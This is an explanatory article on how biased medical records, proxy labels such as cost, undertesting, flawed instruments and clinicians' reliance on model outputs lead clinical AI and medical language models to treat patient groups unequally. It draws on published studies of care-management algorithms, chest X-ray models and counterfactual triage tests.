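# How biased training data and uncritical acceptance of model outputs entrench discrimination in clinical AI

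## What does it mean for clinical AI to entrench discrimination?

Clinical AI is software that has learned from data to make or advise on decisions about patients. Much of it learned from records of past care in which doctors tested, diagnosed and treated some groups of patients less than others with the same medical need. A difference in care that medical need does not explain is called a disparity. Clinical AI entrenches discrimination when it repeats an old disparity in new decisions, and later software then learns from the records of those decisions.

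Suppose a 58-year-old Black man comes to an emergency department with fever and chills. The hospital uses software to estimate each patient's risk of a serious bloodstream infection. Its developers trained it on several years of earlier visits. They counted patients as infected if a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, came back positive, and as uninfected if they never had a culture. In those years, the hospital's doctors took cultures from Black patients somewhat less often than from white patients with the same complaints, so some infected Black patients were labeled uninfected in the data. As a result, the software underestimates the man's risk. His doctor, who has eleven other patients and has usually found the software right, sees the low score and orders no culture. His infection goes unrecorded, and when the developers next update the software, they count him as another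 Black patient with a fever and no infection.

Something like the first link in that chain occurs in real care. In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) matched emergency visits by Black and white adults in Boston and in Ann Arbor, Michigan, on age, sex, complaint and triage score (the nurse's rating of urgency). In the Boston pairs, doctors took blood cultures at 10.3% of white patients' visits and 9.5% of Black patients' visits. White patients in Boston also had complete blood counts more often, by 1.7 percentage points. That gap was 9.1 points before matching, so most of it was associated with the matched factors. Doctors tested troponin, a marker of heart damage, more often in Black patients, at 19.3% of visits compared with 17.2% for white patients. These differences are small, and without knowing who was really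 ill, nobody can say which group's rate was closer to the right one. Chang and colleagues also could not measure how the gaps affect a model without that information, so the claim that they bias it is an inference.

### The four steps of the loop

In the man's case, data shaped a model, the model informed a human decision, and that decision produced new data. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes the same cycle for diagnostic tests in general. Doctors test one group less often than another group at equal risk. Developers then count untested patients as healthy, so the model underestimates risk in the undertested group. Clinicians who act on its estimates continue to test that group too little.

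Chang, Sjoding and Wiens proved that undertesting one group creates no gap in a model's performance if the two groups look alike in the data and the same signs carry the same risk in both. The model then cannot tell the groups apart, so its errors affect both equally. A gap can open when the groups differ in their recorded characteristics and doctors undertest the group at higher risk, or when the same symptoms indicate different risks in different groups, as with heart attacks in women and men. For a gap to open in the invented case, the software's data must include the man's race or something associated with it. The three researchers considered this normal, since medical data contain proxies for race even when developers leave race out.

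Bias can come from a group's scarcity in the training data as well as from undertesting. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ueda, Kakinuma et al., 2023) gives the example of heart-risk models that were trained mainly on men and misjudge risk in women. Too much care for one group can also start the loop. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) points out that affluent communities get more scans and therefore have more recorded thyroid and breast cancers. A model trained on those diagnoses would direct screening towards people who already get plenty of it, and the screening would find still more cancers among them.

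### How a model learns, and how to count its errors

Hospitals use predictive software to estimate, for example, the chance that an inpatient will deteriorate. Other programs look for disease on scans. Doctors also use language models to summarise research, draft notes and answer questions about treatment.

Developers build a predictive model from past cases. Each case has features (age, blood pressure, test results, perhaps the text of the notes) and a label, which is the recorded answer the model is meant to predict, such as a diagnosis, a death or a cost. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, and the developers then check the model on cases they held back. This procedure doesn't test whether the labels are true. Often the records don't contain what developers want to predict, so they use a proxy label, such as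 the cost of a patient's care in place of the need for care.

*Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "label bias" for a label that does not mean the same thing for all patients. It gives the hypothetical example of a model that decides which patients with chest pain should set off an emergency call to the cardiac catheterisation team, the specialists who open blocked heart arteries. If doctors in the past sent too few Black women for the procedure, a model that reproduces those decisions perfectly will also call the team for too few Black women.

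A model can look better or worse depending on what is measured. The table below shows ten invented patients. The two patients in each row are equally ill, but the model predicts half as much risk for the patient from group B as for the patient from group A. The software flags anyone whose predicted risk is 30% or more.

| Row | Infected? | Predicted risk, group A | Predicted risk, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
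| 1 | yes | 80%, flagged | 40%, flagged |
| 2 | no | 50%, flagged | 25% |
| 3 | yes | 36%, flagged | 18% |
| 4 | no | 24% | 12% |
| 5 | no | 10% | 5% |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags. It is two out of two in group A and one out of two in group B. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the condition whom the model flags. It is one in three in group A and zero in group B, so group B seems better served on this measure alone.

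*AUC*, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Each group has six such pairs of patients, and the model ranks five of them correctly in both groups, so its AUC is 0.83 in each. AUC depends only on the order of the patients, so halving every score doesn't change it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a real model for ovarian tumours that has an AUC of 0.91. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, even women at extreme risk of cancer would be advised against advanced surgery, but the AUC would still be 0.91.

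*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. In group A, the average prediction is 40%, and two of the five patients have the infection, so the true rate is also 40%. In group B, the average prediction is 20%, but the true rate is again 40%. A fuller check would compare predicted and true rates at every level of risk, but five patients are too few for that.

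Comparisons across the groups also reveal the fault, which is why Chang, Sjoding and Wiens use a cross-group AUC. In the table, an infected patient from group A outranks an uninfected patient from group B in all six comparisons, but an infected patient from group B outranks an uninfected patient from group A in only three of six. If a hospital has few beds and fills them from the top of the list, infected patients from group B can lose beds to uninfected patients from group A.

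Calculating these figures requires knowing who was infected. Suppose the infected group B patient in row 3 never had a culture and was recorded as healthy. Group B now has one recorded infection among five patients, or 20%, the same as the model's average prediction. The model flags only the patient with the recorded infection, so when checked against the records, its predictions for group B have perfect sensitivity, no false positives and an AUC of 1.

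### Statistical bias, unequal errors and unlawful discrimination

The term "discrimination" can be confusing because it also has a statistical meaning. Statisticians say that a model has good discrimination when it separates people who will have the outcome from people who will not, and AUC measures how well it does this. Paulus and Kent carefully distinguish this meaning from unfair treatment.

Statistical bias means that predictions are systematically too high or too low, like the halved scores of group B. It may affect all patients equally, in which case it is a defect of the model but not a disparity between groups.

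Unequal error rates can appear with no such defect. Paulus and Kent give an example with a condition that affects 20 people in 100 in one group and 30 in 100 in another. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups has equal error rates, but a positive result means a 50% chance of the condition in the first group and about 63% in the second. If the test is adjusted so that a positive result means the same in both, the false positive rate in the second group rises to about 39%. When the underlying rates differ, no model can meet both standards of equality unless it predicts perfectly. The choice between them depends on what the prediction is for. Paulus and Kent think fairness is most at stake where the prediction helps decide who gets something every patient wants, such as a donor organ or a place in intensive care. Where doctor and patient both just want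 an accurate forecast, Paulus and Kent worry more about whether it is accurate for each group.

A model is usually called biased when its errors fall systematically more on one patient group than on another. Whether using it is unlawful is a separate question. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which similar people are treated differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, from disparate impact, in which a formally neutral rule harms one group more than others. Disparate treatment is a causal claim, and Paulus and Kent note that observational data cannot establish it without unverifiable assumptions. Disparate impact starts from a difference in results, but assessing it also requires ethical and political judgement. A gap in sensitivity between groups can be evidence of unlawful discrimination but does not prove it.

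### The clinician's part

A wrong score harms a patient only when someone acts on it or fails to act because of it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes two habits that make this more likely. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and stop looking for evidence against it. The paper reports that earlier research found this effect strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal, as it did for the man with the fever. Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system less after finding that it is usually right. People are least likely to catch its errors when they are also handling several tasks at once and are near the end of a shift. A model that works well for most patients therefore makes staff more likely to overlook its failures on a minority.

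Clinicians can entrench discrimination without being prejudiced. Rajkomar and colleagues imagine an alarm for deteriorating inpatients that misses more Black patients than white ones. Nurses and doctors who rely on the alarm will miss these patients too, because they don't know it works less well for Black patients. If the alarm instead gives more false alarms for Black patients, staff may learn to ignore it for them even when it is right, which Rajkomar and colleagues call dismissal bias. They add that clinicians could also compensate for a weak model by being more vigilant, which would keep its bias from affecting care.

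### The warning of 2019

Rajkomar and colleagues described the retraining loop in December 2018. They wrote that if clinicians accept a model's wrong recommendations, recommended and actual treatment will always match, and the next round of training will preserve the mistake. A month later, Challen and colleagues brought a similar idea to the patient-safety literature in *BMJ Quality & Safety*, where they included it in a list of risks ordered by how soon they expected them to arise.

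Their short-term risks were mostly software faults, such as a mismatch between the patients in the training data and the patients the software is used on. Their long-term risks came from general research on AI safety and concerned systems that keep learning unsupervised. One example was an automatic pump for the blood thinner heparin that produces good readings whenever staff measure clotting but controls it poorly in between. They also identified three medium-term risks.

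The first of the three problems is automation complacency. For example, a busy clinician may stop considering alternatives once a usually dependable system agrees with the diagnosis. The second is reinforcement of outmoded practice, which happens because a model trained on past care tends to reproduce it. When regulators withdraw a dangerous drug, a programmer can change a hand-written rule at once, but there are no past data on care without the drug from which a trained model could learn. The third is a self-fulfilling prediction, which changes care so that the predicted outcome becomes more likely. For example, a system might predict that certain cancer patients will do badly, so doctors give them palliative care, which eases symptoms, instead of treatment aimed at a cure. The patients do badly, and the data from which the system learns now support its prediction. Researchers have since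 worked out formally when such a prediction also passes tests of accuracy, and have simulated the effects of repeated retraining.

Challen and colleagues wrote about patient safety in general. They mentioned that software might perpetuate inequality but considered this outside their scope. The three risks lead to discrimination when the care in the records differs by group. Paulus and Kent give an example from intensive care. Suppose a model is trained on death rates from many hospitals, some of which treat patients less aggressively or less well. It will assign a higher risk of death to the kinds of patients those hospitals see. Doctors elsewhere who use the model may then withdraw treatment from such patients earlier, so more of them die.

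All this was largely prediction. Challen and colleagues expected software that recommends treatments to emerge from research in the coming years. In July 2019, *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence* (Challen, 2019) described US approvals of machine-learning systems for diagnostic support as only just emerging.

Clinical AI is now routine. ASTP (2025), the US health department's office for technology policy, found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. The most common use was to predict the course or risks of inpatients' illness. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians reported at least one use of AI in their practice, though only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture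 in physician workflows* that by November, more than half of the physicians who answered a survey by Doximity, which runs a professional network for doctors, used AI daily.

Much of the growth is in tools that answer clinical questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly users of one such tool, OpenEvidence, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and that 51.9% of their queries concerned clinical decisions. Evidence on patient outcomes has grown far more slowly. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that of the 1,357 AI devices the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early December 2025, researchers had evaluated three on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

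## How do medical records teach a model to treat patient groups differently?

Besides a patient's health, medical records show what an insurer paid, which tests a doctor ordered, what a social worker thought of a child and what a sensor measured through the skin. When these entries differ between groups of equally ill patients, a model trained on them learns those differences as well as the medical patterns.

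### Cost in place of need

The best-documented case is a model that American hospitals and insurers used in the 2010s to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals ranked patients by predicted need. Industry estimates at the time suggested that tools of this kind scored about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had access unusual for outside researchers to the model's inputs, its scores, the label its manufacturer had chosen and the patients' later health.

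The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The model used the previous year's insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically nominated patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

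Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. Among patients who scored at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The manufacturer had trained the model to predict the cost of each patient's care, and the model did this well for both races. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients' care $4,995. A calibration check against cost, the training label, would have found almost nothing wrong. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than white patients' care. Black patients had less inpatient surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency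 visits and dialysis.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap in spending. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients can still struggle with transport, childcare and time off work. Black patients also trust the health system less on average, and some doctors perceive and treat them differently. Because of this gap, a model that predicted cost accurately gave biased estimates of need.

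To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a real model would have to predict. The researchers also trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, each with a different label. These models are a better guide to what developers could achieve, and the table shows whom each one placed in its top 3%.

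| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it identified. This made the model better at finding sick patients, though worse at finding expensive ones.

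The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They tested the new label on existing data, so the result doesn't show whether patients' care would become fairer.

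Doctors' involvement in enrolment made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

### Patients nobody tested

A diagnosis measures illness more directly than cost does, but only patients who were examined can have one. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens call a difference in testing rates between groups "disparate censorship", because whether a patient is ill is more often unknown in the group that is tested less.

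Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients with fever from each of two groups, A and B. In each group, 200 patients have clear signs of infection, and 60 of them are infected. The other 800 have vague signs, and 40 of them are infected. Doctors take blood cultures from 90% of the patients with clear signs in group A but only 60% in group B. For patients with vague signs, the rates are 50% in group A and 25% in group B. Assume that the cultures are always right, that infected and uninfected patients in the same group with the same signs are equally likely to have one, and that developers count everyone without a culture as uninfected.

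| Signs | True risk in both groups | Recorded risk, group A | Recorded risk, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60 of 200 (30%) | 54 of 200 (27%) | 36 of 200 (18%) |
| Vague | 40 of 800 (5%) | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 10 of 800 (1.25%) |

A model that can tell the groups apart will learn the recorded risks. If the hospital sets an alarm to go off at a predicted risk of 20%, the alarm will go off for all 200 patients with clear signs in group A and for nobody in group B. It will miss all 60 patients in group B who have both clear signs and an infection.

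A model that cannot tell the groups apart will learn their average rate. Among patients with clear signs, that is 90 recorded infections in 400 patients, or 22.5%, so the alarm goes off for these patients in both groups. The model still underestimates the risk, but equally for everyone. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens proved that undertesting creates no gap in this case.

They also found that the effect depends on which group is undertested. In a simulation, they undertested the group with more disease, and the gap in the model's performance between the groups grew as more cases went unrecorded. When they instead undertested the group with less disease, which had fewer cases to miss, the difference in AUC between the groups never exceeded 0.01.

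Known differences in real testing are much smaller than in the invented hospital. In the matched Boston visits that Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues compared, doctors took cultures from Black patients about 8% less often than from white patients. If the same gap held among infected patients, the model would predict a risk of about 25% for a Black patient and 27% for an equally ill white patient. This difference would mainly affect patients close to the alarm's threshold.

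The same study found that in Boston, 37.7% of white patients' visits and 35.0% of Black patients' visits led to hospital admission. This gap partly explained the difference in testing. Developers could avoid false labels by training only on patients who had the test, but Chang and colleagues warn that this can discard most of the data and produce a model that doesn't apply to untested patients, who are often the ones a doctor needs advice about.

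### Disease on chest X-rays

Doctors can also perform a test and misread it. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, looked for the effects of such misreadings in models trained on 707,626 chest X-rays from hospitals in Boston and Stanford and from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, using "no finding" when a report mentioned none of the diseases on its list. The researchers counted an underdiagnosis whenever a model predicted "no finding" for a patient whose label named a disease.

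Only the Boston collection included race and insurance. There, the models underdiagnosed women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) more often than other patients. They also underdiagnosed Hispanic women more often than white women. The opposite error, in which a model flags disease in a healthy patient, was less common in the groups with more underdiagnosis. Random mistakes would have increased both error rates, so the models were biased towards labelling these patients healthy.

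The Stanford images showed a similar pattern for sex and age. In the NIH collection, however, men and patients over 80 were underdiagnosed most often. The researchers suspected that small sample sizes were partly responsible. The NIH hospital also differs from the others in that it admits only patients with illnesses it is studying.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggested that doctors had underdiagnosed some groups in the past and that the models amplified this. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the experiment could not show this. Suppose radiologists often miss pneumonia in Black patients and a model learns to miss it too. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so they would have the same false labels. The model's mistakes would match those labels and the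 comparison would show no gap, while a fair model that recognised the pneumonia would be marked wrong.

Bernhardt and colleagues offered another explanation for the gap. At Stanford, 7% of white women over 40 were labelled "no finding", compared with 15% of white women under 40 and 21% of Black women under 40. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had used the same threshold for everyone. A model with a single threshold tends to classify more people as healthy, including some who are ill, in groups with more healthy people. Bernhardt and colleagues argued that the experiment could not separate faults in the models from faults in the data, but they did not claim that the models were fair.

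Researchers have since found similar gaps in newer models. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, which learned from X-rays and their written reports without any disease labels. They compared it with three radiologists on 666 Stanford images for which other radiologists had provided reference diagnoses. CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, but its rate of missed disease differed more between groups than theirs did. Radiologists who tried to identify race from the X-rays did little better than chance. But a simple classifier trained on CheXzero's internal representation of the images could identify Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, so CheXzero had the information it would need to treat the groups differently.

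The reference diagnoses make faulty test labels a less likely explanation here, though the radiologists providing them could make the same errors as one another. Differences in disease rates are still a possible cause. In the Boston collection, CheXzero's underdiagnosis rate was about 20 percentage points higher in women aged 18 to 40 than in women over 80. Bernhardt and colleagues would expect this kind of gap because younger women are more often healthy.

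*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) also found performance gaps on the Stanford images, and the gap by race was larger than the gaps by age or sex. Radiologists disagreed with each other about equally often for each group, so label errors are, according to the paper, unlikely to be a major cause. But disagreement rates don't reveal errors that radiologists share, such as all missing the same disease in the same patients. Researchers have found these gaps repeatedly, but it is still unclear how much of them comes from past neglect.

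### Staff judgements in the chart

Some entries in a medical record are opinions. Foltz, Badolato and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Health Flag Use by Race and Ethnicity*, studied 5,121 mental-health visits to a children's emergency department in an American city between 2020 and 2022. A psychiatric social worker fills in a short form on matters such as the child's history of violence, recent threats and impulsiveness in the department. The form does not produce a score, so the social worker considers the answers and flags the child's risk of aggression as low, moderate or high.

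Staff used the form about equally often for all groups, but they flagged 19.8% of Black children as high risk, compared with 9.8% of white children and 4.7% of Hispanic children. After adjustment for age, sex and insurance, the odds of a high-risk flag were 1.7 times as high for Black children as for white children.

These differences could reflect how the children behaved, so Foltz and colleagues also compared 299 cases in which the form recorded a history of violence but no other aggressive behaviour. Staff gave a high-risk flag to 72 of 222 Black children (32.4%) and 3 of 28 white children (10.7%). The odds of a flag were four times as high for Black children, but staff flagged so few white children that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 13.7. The social workers may also have known things that the form did not record.

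A high-risk flag triggers an alert at every later visit within the health system, and the alert stays in the chart even if another social worker assesses the child as low risk. A developer who wants to predict violence might use the flag as a proxy label because it is already in the record. The model would then learn to predict which children social workers flag, and these may not be the children who hurt someone. Foltz and colleagues did not train such a model, so this is an inference. Recorded assaults would be a better label, although they too depend on what staff choose to report.

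Clinicians' opinions of patients also enter the record through their notes. *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence* (2025), a review, reports that Sun and colleagues found Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of having at least one negative description in their notes. Any model that uses the text of the notes, including a language model, receives these descriptions as input.

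### Instruments that misread some patients

Measurements can be biased too. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen by shining light through it. Carey, Pang and de Kamps (2024), in *Fairness in AI for healthcare*, point out that it is less accurate for patients with darker skin when their oxygen is low, which is when the reading matters most. Their sources include a study of inpatients in US veterans' hospitals between 2013 and 2019. They also mention that blood pressure readings can be inaccurate for patients of different body sizes.

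Suppose an oximeter shows 92% for a dark-skinned patient whose true oxygen level is 87%. The hospital's model has learned, mostly from light-skinned patients, that a reading of 92% is only mildly worrying. The model will therefore underestimate this patient's risk, even if every label in its training data was correct.

The reading can also make the label wrong. If the developers define deterioration as an oxygen reading below 90%, they will record this patient as stable.

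More data could help with the first problem but not the second. A model could learn that a reading of 92% is more dangerous for dark-skinned patients if the data included enough of them and the label, such as death, didn't depend on the oximeter. It would also need some information about skin tone, for which race is only a rough substitute. When the label comes from the oximeter, further readings repeat the error, so developers would need a better measurement, such as a laboratory test of arterial blood. The oximeter's inaccuracy is well established, but Carey and colleagues did not measure how much it biases any model.

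### Too few patients

Medical data also contain too few patients from some groups. Carey and colleagues note that clinical trials tend to exclude children, women of childbearing age, older people with several illnesses, and people who cannot easily give consent. Routine records include more of these patients, but may still contain only a handful of cases of a rare disease in a small group.

In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026), Pham, Nguyen and colleagues measured how often X-ray models miss rare findings. One of their test sets contained 78,946 images from Boston and included 13 rare types of finding, with 48 to 454 cases each. A standard model missed 86% of these cases overall and 96% in the racial group it served worst. Giving more weight to rare findings in small groups during training made almost no difference overall.

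Part of the problem was the threshold at which the model reported a finding. The usual method sets it to balance missed cases against false alarms. Pham and colleagues lowered the thresholds for rare findings in the model that gave extra weight to small groups, without retraining it, choosing values to help whichever group the model served worst. The share of missed cases fell from 87% to 74% overall, and from 95% to 88% in the worst-served racial group.

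Lowering the thresholds tripled the number of reported rare findings, from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 images, and radiologists would have to check them. It didn't change how the model ranked patients, so the AUC stayed the same. Most of the cases still fell below the lower thresholds.

Scarcity also makes it hard to check a model. Pham and colleagues' other test set, from Vietnam, had 1,500 images but only 56 cases of rare findings, and one finding had just three cases. With three cases, one more miss raises the miss rate by 33 percentage points, and dividing the cases by sex or age leaves even fewer in each group.

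However, a model can work well for groups that were scarce or absent in its training data. *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion* cites a study by Noseworthy and colleagues of a model that detects a weakly pumping heart. Although they trained it on non-Hispanic white patients, it performed consistently across racial and ethnic groups in a separate set of patients. By contrast, the heart-risk models trained mainly on data from men inaccurately estimate women's risk. Underrepresentation does the most harm when a disease looks different in the underrepresented group.

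### When more data would help

Bernhardt and colleagues distinguish two situations. In the first, the same signs mean the same disease in every group, but some groups are smaller, younger or healthier than others. Developers can then adjust the mix of patients, each group's weight in training or the decision threshold. Adding patients from a small group also helps. In the second, similar images have different labels in different groups because doctors overlooked disease in one group. Bernhardt and colleagues think having experts relabel the images is the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one.

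Unequal testing and biased flags are problems of the second kind. With ten times as many patients, the recorded risks in the invented hospital would still be 27% and 18%, but the estimates would be more certain. More insurance claims would likewise give a more precise estimate of how much less hospitals and insurers spend on Black patients, and a model that predicts cost would still reproduce the difference.

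Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, tested the effects of group size and false labels. They used 192,090 mammograms, grouped by make of scanner, and trained a model to recognise dense breast tissue. Hologic machines had produced 89.0% of the images, GE machines 8.3% and Fujifilm machines 2.7%. With the original labels, the model's sensitivity was 92.3% for Fujifilm and 91.5% for Hologic, so the smallest group's 5,130 images were apparently enough for the model to do as well on it as on the largest.

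The researchers then took one group and falsely changed the labels of 30% of its patients with moderately dense tissue from "dense" to "not dense". When the group was Fujifilm patients, the model's sensitivity for them fell to 75.0%, while the other two groups were almost unaffected. When the group was a random third of all images, which the model could not distinguish from the rest, any loss of sensitivity was about equal across the collection. These results fit the proof by Chang, Sjoding and Wiens.

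False labels also affected a large group. When the researchers changed the labels of Hologic patients, the model's sensitivity for them fell to 51.8%. Most of this loss came from how the researchers set the threshold for flagging an image as dense. They chose it on a separate set of images so that the model would flag 10% of those labelled "not dense". Some of these images did show dense tissue, so flagging them correctly counted as a false alarm, and the threshold had to be higher to keep false alarms at 10%.

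Sensitivity for Hologic images was 89.8% when the separate set used to choose the threshold had correct labels, even though the training labels were still false. A hospital that can recheck only some of its labels could therefore start with that set. This would help a small group less. For Fujifilm images, correct labels in that set raised sensitivity only from 72.8% to 75.0%, because the threshold depended mostly on Hologic images.

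## Do the language models now used in medicine treat patient groups differently?

A hospital can't check the training data of a general language model the way it can recheck the labels in its own mammogram collection, because a company trained the model on a vast amount of text that the hospital never sees. Researchers therefore look for bias by changing one detail about a patient and comparing the model's answers. In the models they have tested, mostly from 2024 and 2025, mentioning a patient's race, income, housing or sexual orientation sometimes changes the recommended care. The change doesn't always go against the disadvantaged group. For example, several models rate Black patients as more urgent than otherwise identical white patients.

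### How a language model picks up group differences

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in text such as books, websites and articles, and it picks up medical errors in the same way as medical facts. *Same child, different risk* cites a test by Omiye and colleagues in which four commercial models repeated debunked claims about race and medicine. Training on accurate text can also cause errors. Researchers have found higher rates of depression among gay and transgender people, partly because of discrimination. A model that has learned this association might suggest a mental health assessment for a gay man with a sprained ankle.

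Developers then tune the model by training it further, for example on medical text or on examples of good answers. If the examples are past clinical decisions, the model can learn the biases in them. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) relies on this effect: it tunes a language model to reproduce the triage decisions of hospital staff, then changes the patient's sex to look for bias in those decisions. Developers can also put example cases in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) included this method in its tests of triage models. Biased examples in the prompt could influence the answers without any further training.

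The patient's notes are a third source. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* describes how staff copy terms such as "drug addict" and "non-compliant" from one note to the next, so these terms may still be in the chart when a model processes it years later. Deleting the patient's race from the notes may not be enough. Zhang (2026) tested 32 other details that might reveal a patient's background or affect how a model treats them in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*.

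Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the care-management model's bias to its cost label, but a general language model has no such label to check. Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, point out that the developers of closed models such as GPT-4 do not disclose the training text. They add that vendors update models without notice, so a hospital may not know whether its doctors are still using the model it tested.

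### One patient described twice

A counterfactual test gives a model the same case twice with only the patient's group changed. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, built such pairs from the emergency records of a Boston hospital. One pair, in shortened form, reads:

- A white man of 47 has a fever two days after a medical procedure. He has no cough, pain or other symptom that points to a cause. He has had a sudden cardiac arrest in the past.
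- A Black man of 47 has a fever two days after a medical procedure. He has no cough, pain or other symptom that points to a cause. He has had a sudden cardiac arrest in the past.

Five copies of Qwen3 rated each version on the Emergency Severity Index, a triage scale from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). All five rated the white man 3, while only two gave the Black man that score and the other three rated him 2.

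A single pair proves little because language models usually generate text with some randomness and can give different answers to the same question. Random changes should favour each group about equally often, so researchers run many cases and count the changes in each direction.

### Nine models and 1.7 million answers

The largest such test of medical advice appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, a team led by Mahmud Omar gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* reports that half of the cases were real and half were synthetic.

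The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluation when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients and no further testing more often for low-income patients. A later review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, notes that these patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for the large number of comparisons.

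*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller version of the study, shows how much the effect depended on the decision. It tested GPT-4o and eight openly available models on 500 synthetic cases, each presented once without a label and once with each of 23 labels. It then measured the average difference between each model's answers for a labelled group and its answers for the unlabelled patient. The table shows the smallest and largest of these differences on a scale from 0 to 100.

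| Decision | Least affected model | Most affected model |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent or not urgent | 0.7 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 2.3 (GPT-4o) |
| How much testing | 0.3 (Gemma-2-9B) | 1.2 (Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2-72B) |
| Level of care, from outpatient to intensive care | 1.0 (Gemma-2-27B) | 2.4 (Phi-3.5-mini) |
| Mental health assessment | 2.2 (Gemma-2-9B) | 25.0 (Qwen-2-72B) |

The labels had little effect on urgency, testing or level of care. Only two of the nine models showed statistically significant differences in urgency. The labels had a much larger effect on recommendations for mental health assessment. In one case, a 45-year-old had back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the models recommended no mental health assessment when the patient was unlabelled, but recommended one when the patient was labelled as, for example, gay or transgender. Two physicians reviewed cases like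 this and found no clinical reason for an assessment.

The same thing happened in the back pain case when the label was "heterosexual". Sexual orientation is an odd detail to include in a case of back strain, and a model may give weight to any such detail simply because it is mentioned. Part of the difference from the unlabelled patient may therefore come from having any label at all. But the choice of label also mattered, since across all the cases gay, bisexual and transgender patients got more of these recommendations than heterosexual patients did.

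Omar and colleagues concluded that neither a model's size nor whether it was openly available affected its bias. But the models still differed greatly. On mental health, the most affected model's score was 11 times that of the least affected. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, which tested three Chinese models, also found that bias varied by model and task. For example, Qwen suggested transfers more often for uninsured patients, but estimated that women needed less pain medication.

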